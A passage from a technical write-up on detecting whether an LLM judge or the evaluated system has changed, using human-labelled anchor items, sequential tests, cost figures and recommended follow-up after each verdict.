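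In a harder test, Li gave the same judge model a stricter scoring prompt, which told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This prompt lowered the average score on four of the five HelpSteer2 qualities by 0.04 to 0.15, and on all four TL;DR qualities by 0.10 to 0.23. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120, in which the monitor returned "judge".

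| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

Li gives the last TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the paper's table contains only 120 runs for that setting. Half the runs in each column also included a real regression in the system. Li counts "judge" as correct for these runs too, so in 53 of the 110 successes on HelpSteer2, the monitor found the judge change but did not report that the system had also got worse.

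When only the system changed, the monitor returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It attributed the regression to the judge in two runs on each dataset and missed it in the rest.

A common alternative is to run an ordinary z-test at the 5% level on the recent gap between the judge and the human labels after every new result. This raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams, compared with 3% for the e-process, which allows for repeated checks. Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector that Li calibrated on separate unchanged streams, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the lenient judge in only 8% of runs.

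Li puts the cost at about 0.64 times that of scoring every item with the strong judge. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125, the sampled items for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. The 300-item guard window lengthens monitoring and raises the HelpSteer2 figure to between 0.68 and 0.71. None of these figures includes the human labels. At Li's prices, the strong judge could score all 1,200 items for $1.87, so the saving on one stream is well under a dollar, and 200 human labels would probably cost far more than that. The reason to use anchors is to avoid a wrong diagnosis, which could lead to withdrawing a model update that did no harm.

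Li also compared three ways of choosing which items the strong judge scores: uniformly, by topic, or with a bandit algorithm. They performed similarly. At a 30% sampling rate, each missed a single-topic regression in about 28% of runs. This agrees with Sfyraki and Wang's finding that a constant sampling rate is hard to beat when estimating an average.

### The anchors have to react first

The monitor's accuracy depends on how quickly the anchor alarm fires after the judge changes. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored every 20 items, the main alarm usually fired long before the anchor alarm. On HelpSteer2, with an artificial drop of 0.25 and a 50-item guard window, the monitor then wrongly attributed 48 of 60 pure judge changes to the system. On TL;DR, it did so for 58 of 60.

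Improving the main monitor can make attribution worse, because it then reacts faster to the judge's altered scores. With the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 and one anchor every five items, the share of judge changes wrongly attributed to the system rose from 7% to 33% as the main sampling rate rose from 10% to 30%. An evaluator who scores more new items therefore needs more frequent anchors or a longer guard window.

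These delays are long for an evaluation of 1,000 trials. On HelpSteer2, the anchors took a median of 370 items to detect the stricter prompt, and a "system" verdict also has to wait for the guard window. An evaluator with a small budget could instead rescore all 200 anchors as soon as the main alarm fires, which would cost about 31 cents at Li's prices.

Delays may be longer if the change comes late, because Li's stakes depend on the average of past gaps and a long quiet period can leave them small when the judge changes. The tests always placed the change after 300 items, so they don't show how large this effect is. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) addresses the problem by starting a new e-process at every step and adding up the values of all of them. This method limits how often false alarms occur, for example to one per 1,000 results on average, and its detection delay need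 not grow with the time before the change. Li instead limits the chance of *any* false alarm, which is stricter and typically makes later changes slower to detect. For a monitor that runs for months, occasional false alarms may be preferable to slower detection.

### Changes that the anchors miss

Anchors reveal changes in how the judge scores old items, which may not resemble the new ones. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that even an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people when the conversations it scores change. If a customer-service agent starts making a new kind of mistake that the judge does not recognize, the anchor scores stay the same. The main monitor may not react either, because the judge passes the faulty answers.

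Finding such mistakes requires fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that samples about 300 new items each week, weighted towards recent additions to its catalogue, and has at least three people rate them. The team accepts the judge if it agrees with the raters about as well as they agree with each other, so a week of hard-to-rate items does not count against it. The judge passed every check during a large online trial, but the weekly reviews still revealed patterns of failure that the agreement scores alone would not have shown.

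Li's anchor test can also miss a judge change that affects only one kind of item, because the test pools all topics. If few anchors concern refunds, a new judge that is stricter only about refunds would barely change the average gap. Testing each topic separately would detect the change more easily but need more anchors.

Errors in the human labels have little effect on detection, because the same labels appear in both $g_0$ and the later gaps and cancel when the monitor compares the averages. A mislabelled anchor may add noise, but it does not make an unchanged judge look stricter. An evaluator could detect a change without human labels by comparing each new score with the old judge's score for the same item. The evaluator does need the labels to decide which judge is better. If the raters missed a policy violation that the new judge catches, the improvement counts as an error. People also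 have to label the anchors again when the standard changes, such as after an airline rewrites its refund policy.

Because the labels cancel, the test detects only changes in the average score. A judge that becomes stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones could leave that average unchanged. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a change of this kind when they compared successive versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The newer Mistral model instead gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its written comments still distinguished between them.

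The shift on the anchors can also differ in size from the shift on the wider pool. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the pool. In a later comparison, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and 0.73 stricter on the pool. Subtracting the anchor shift from every score would have corrected too much for Gemma 4 and too little for GPT-5.5.

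### What to do after each verdict

If the verdict is "judge", the recorded scores are no longer comparable, but the stored outputs are still good evidence about the model. The evaluator should rescore them with the new judge and rebuild each arm's counts from the new scores. In the opening example, this takes 100 judge calls and no new trials. A's recorded failure rate becomes about 70% and B's about 60%, which restores the correct order. The standard error of the gap falls from 11 points to about 7, because one judge has now scored all 200 trials.

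Before rescoring, the evaluator should check that the new judge is fit to use. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls on labelled anchors, with a different response to each kind of change:

| Result on the anchors | Response |
|---|---|
| Most items get the same score, or good and bad items are hard to tell apart | Do not use the new judge |
| The order of the items changes by more than it does between two runs of one judge | Rescore the stored outputs, or keep the old judge |
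| Scores move up or down but the order holds | Adjust the old scores to the new scale |

They set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two later pairs of models. Both audits recommended adjustment. For the GPT pair, the two judges gave opposite pass/fail verdicts on 33% of the wider pool before adjustment and 19% after. A bandit algorithm would still be learning from many wrong verdicts. When the stored outputs are available, rescoring them is safer than adjustment and usually much cheaper than running an agent again.

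Rescoring is possible only if the evaluator has kept the full transcripts and any other evidence the judge needs, such as the final state of the database. The judge's raw replies are also worth keeping. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran experiments with debating judges in which the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round reply. They had not stored the replies, so they could not tell how much of the large change in verdicts came from the debate and how much from this default. Updating the program that reads the replies can shift the anchor scores just as a new judge model can, so a "judge" verdict means that some part of the scoring process changed, not necessarily the judge model.

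After a "system" verdict, rescoring the stored outputs does not help, because they came from the old system. The allocator has to run new trials, starting with checks across the scenarios that the change might affect. It can discard the old counts or keep them as a weakened prior, as it would after an announced update. The main monitor should test each scenario separately or use only trials on a fixed schedule, so that the allocator's choices do not cause a false alarm.

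If both alarms fire, Li's rule returns "judge", but the system may have changed too. The evaluator can check by having one judge score outputs from before and after the alarms on the same scenarios. A difference in scores larger than chance would explain must then come from the outputs, and the affected scenarios need new trials as well.

When the verdict is "none", the allocator can keep using its existing counts. It should still reserve a fixed share of trials for regular checks, since the monitor returned "none" in 17 of the 60 HelpSteer2 runs in which the system had got worse.
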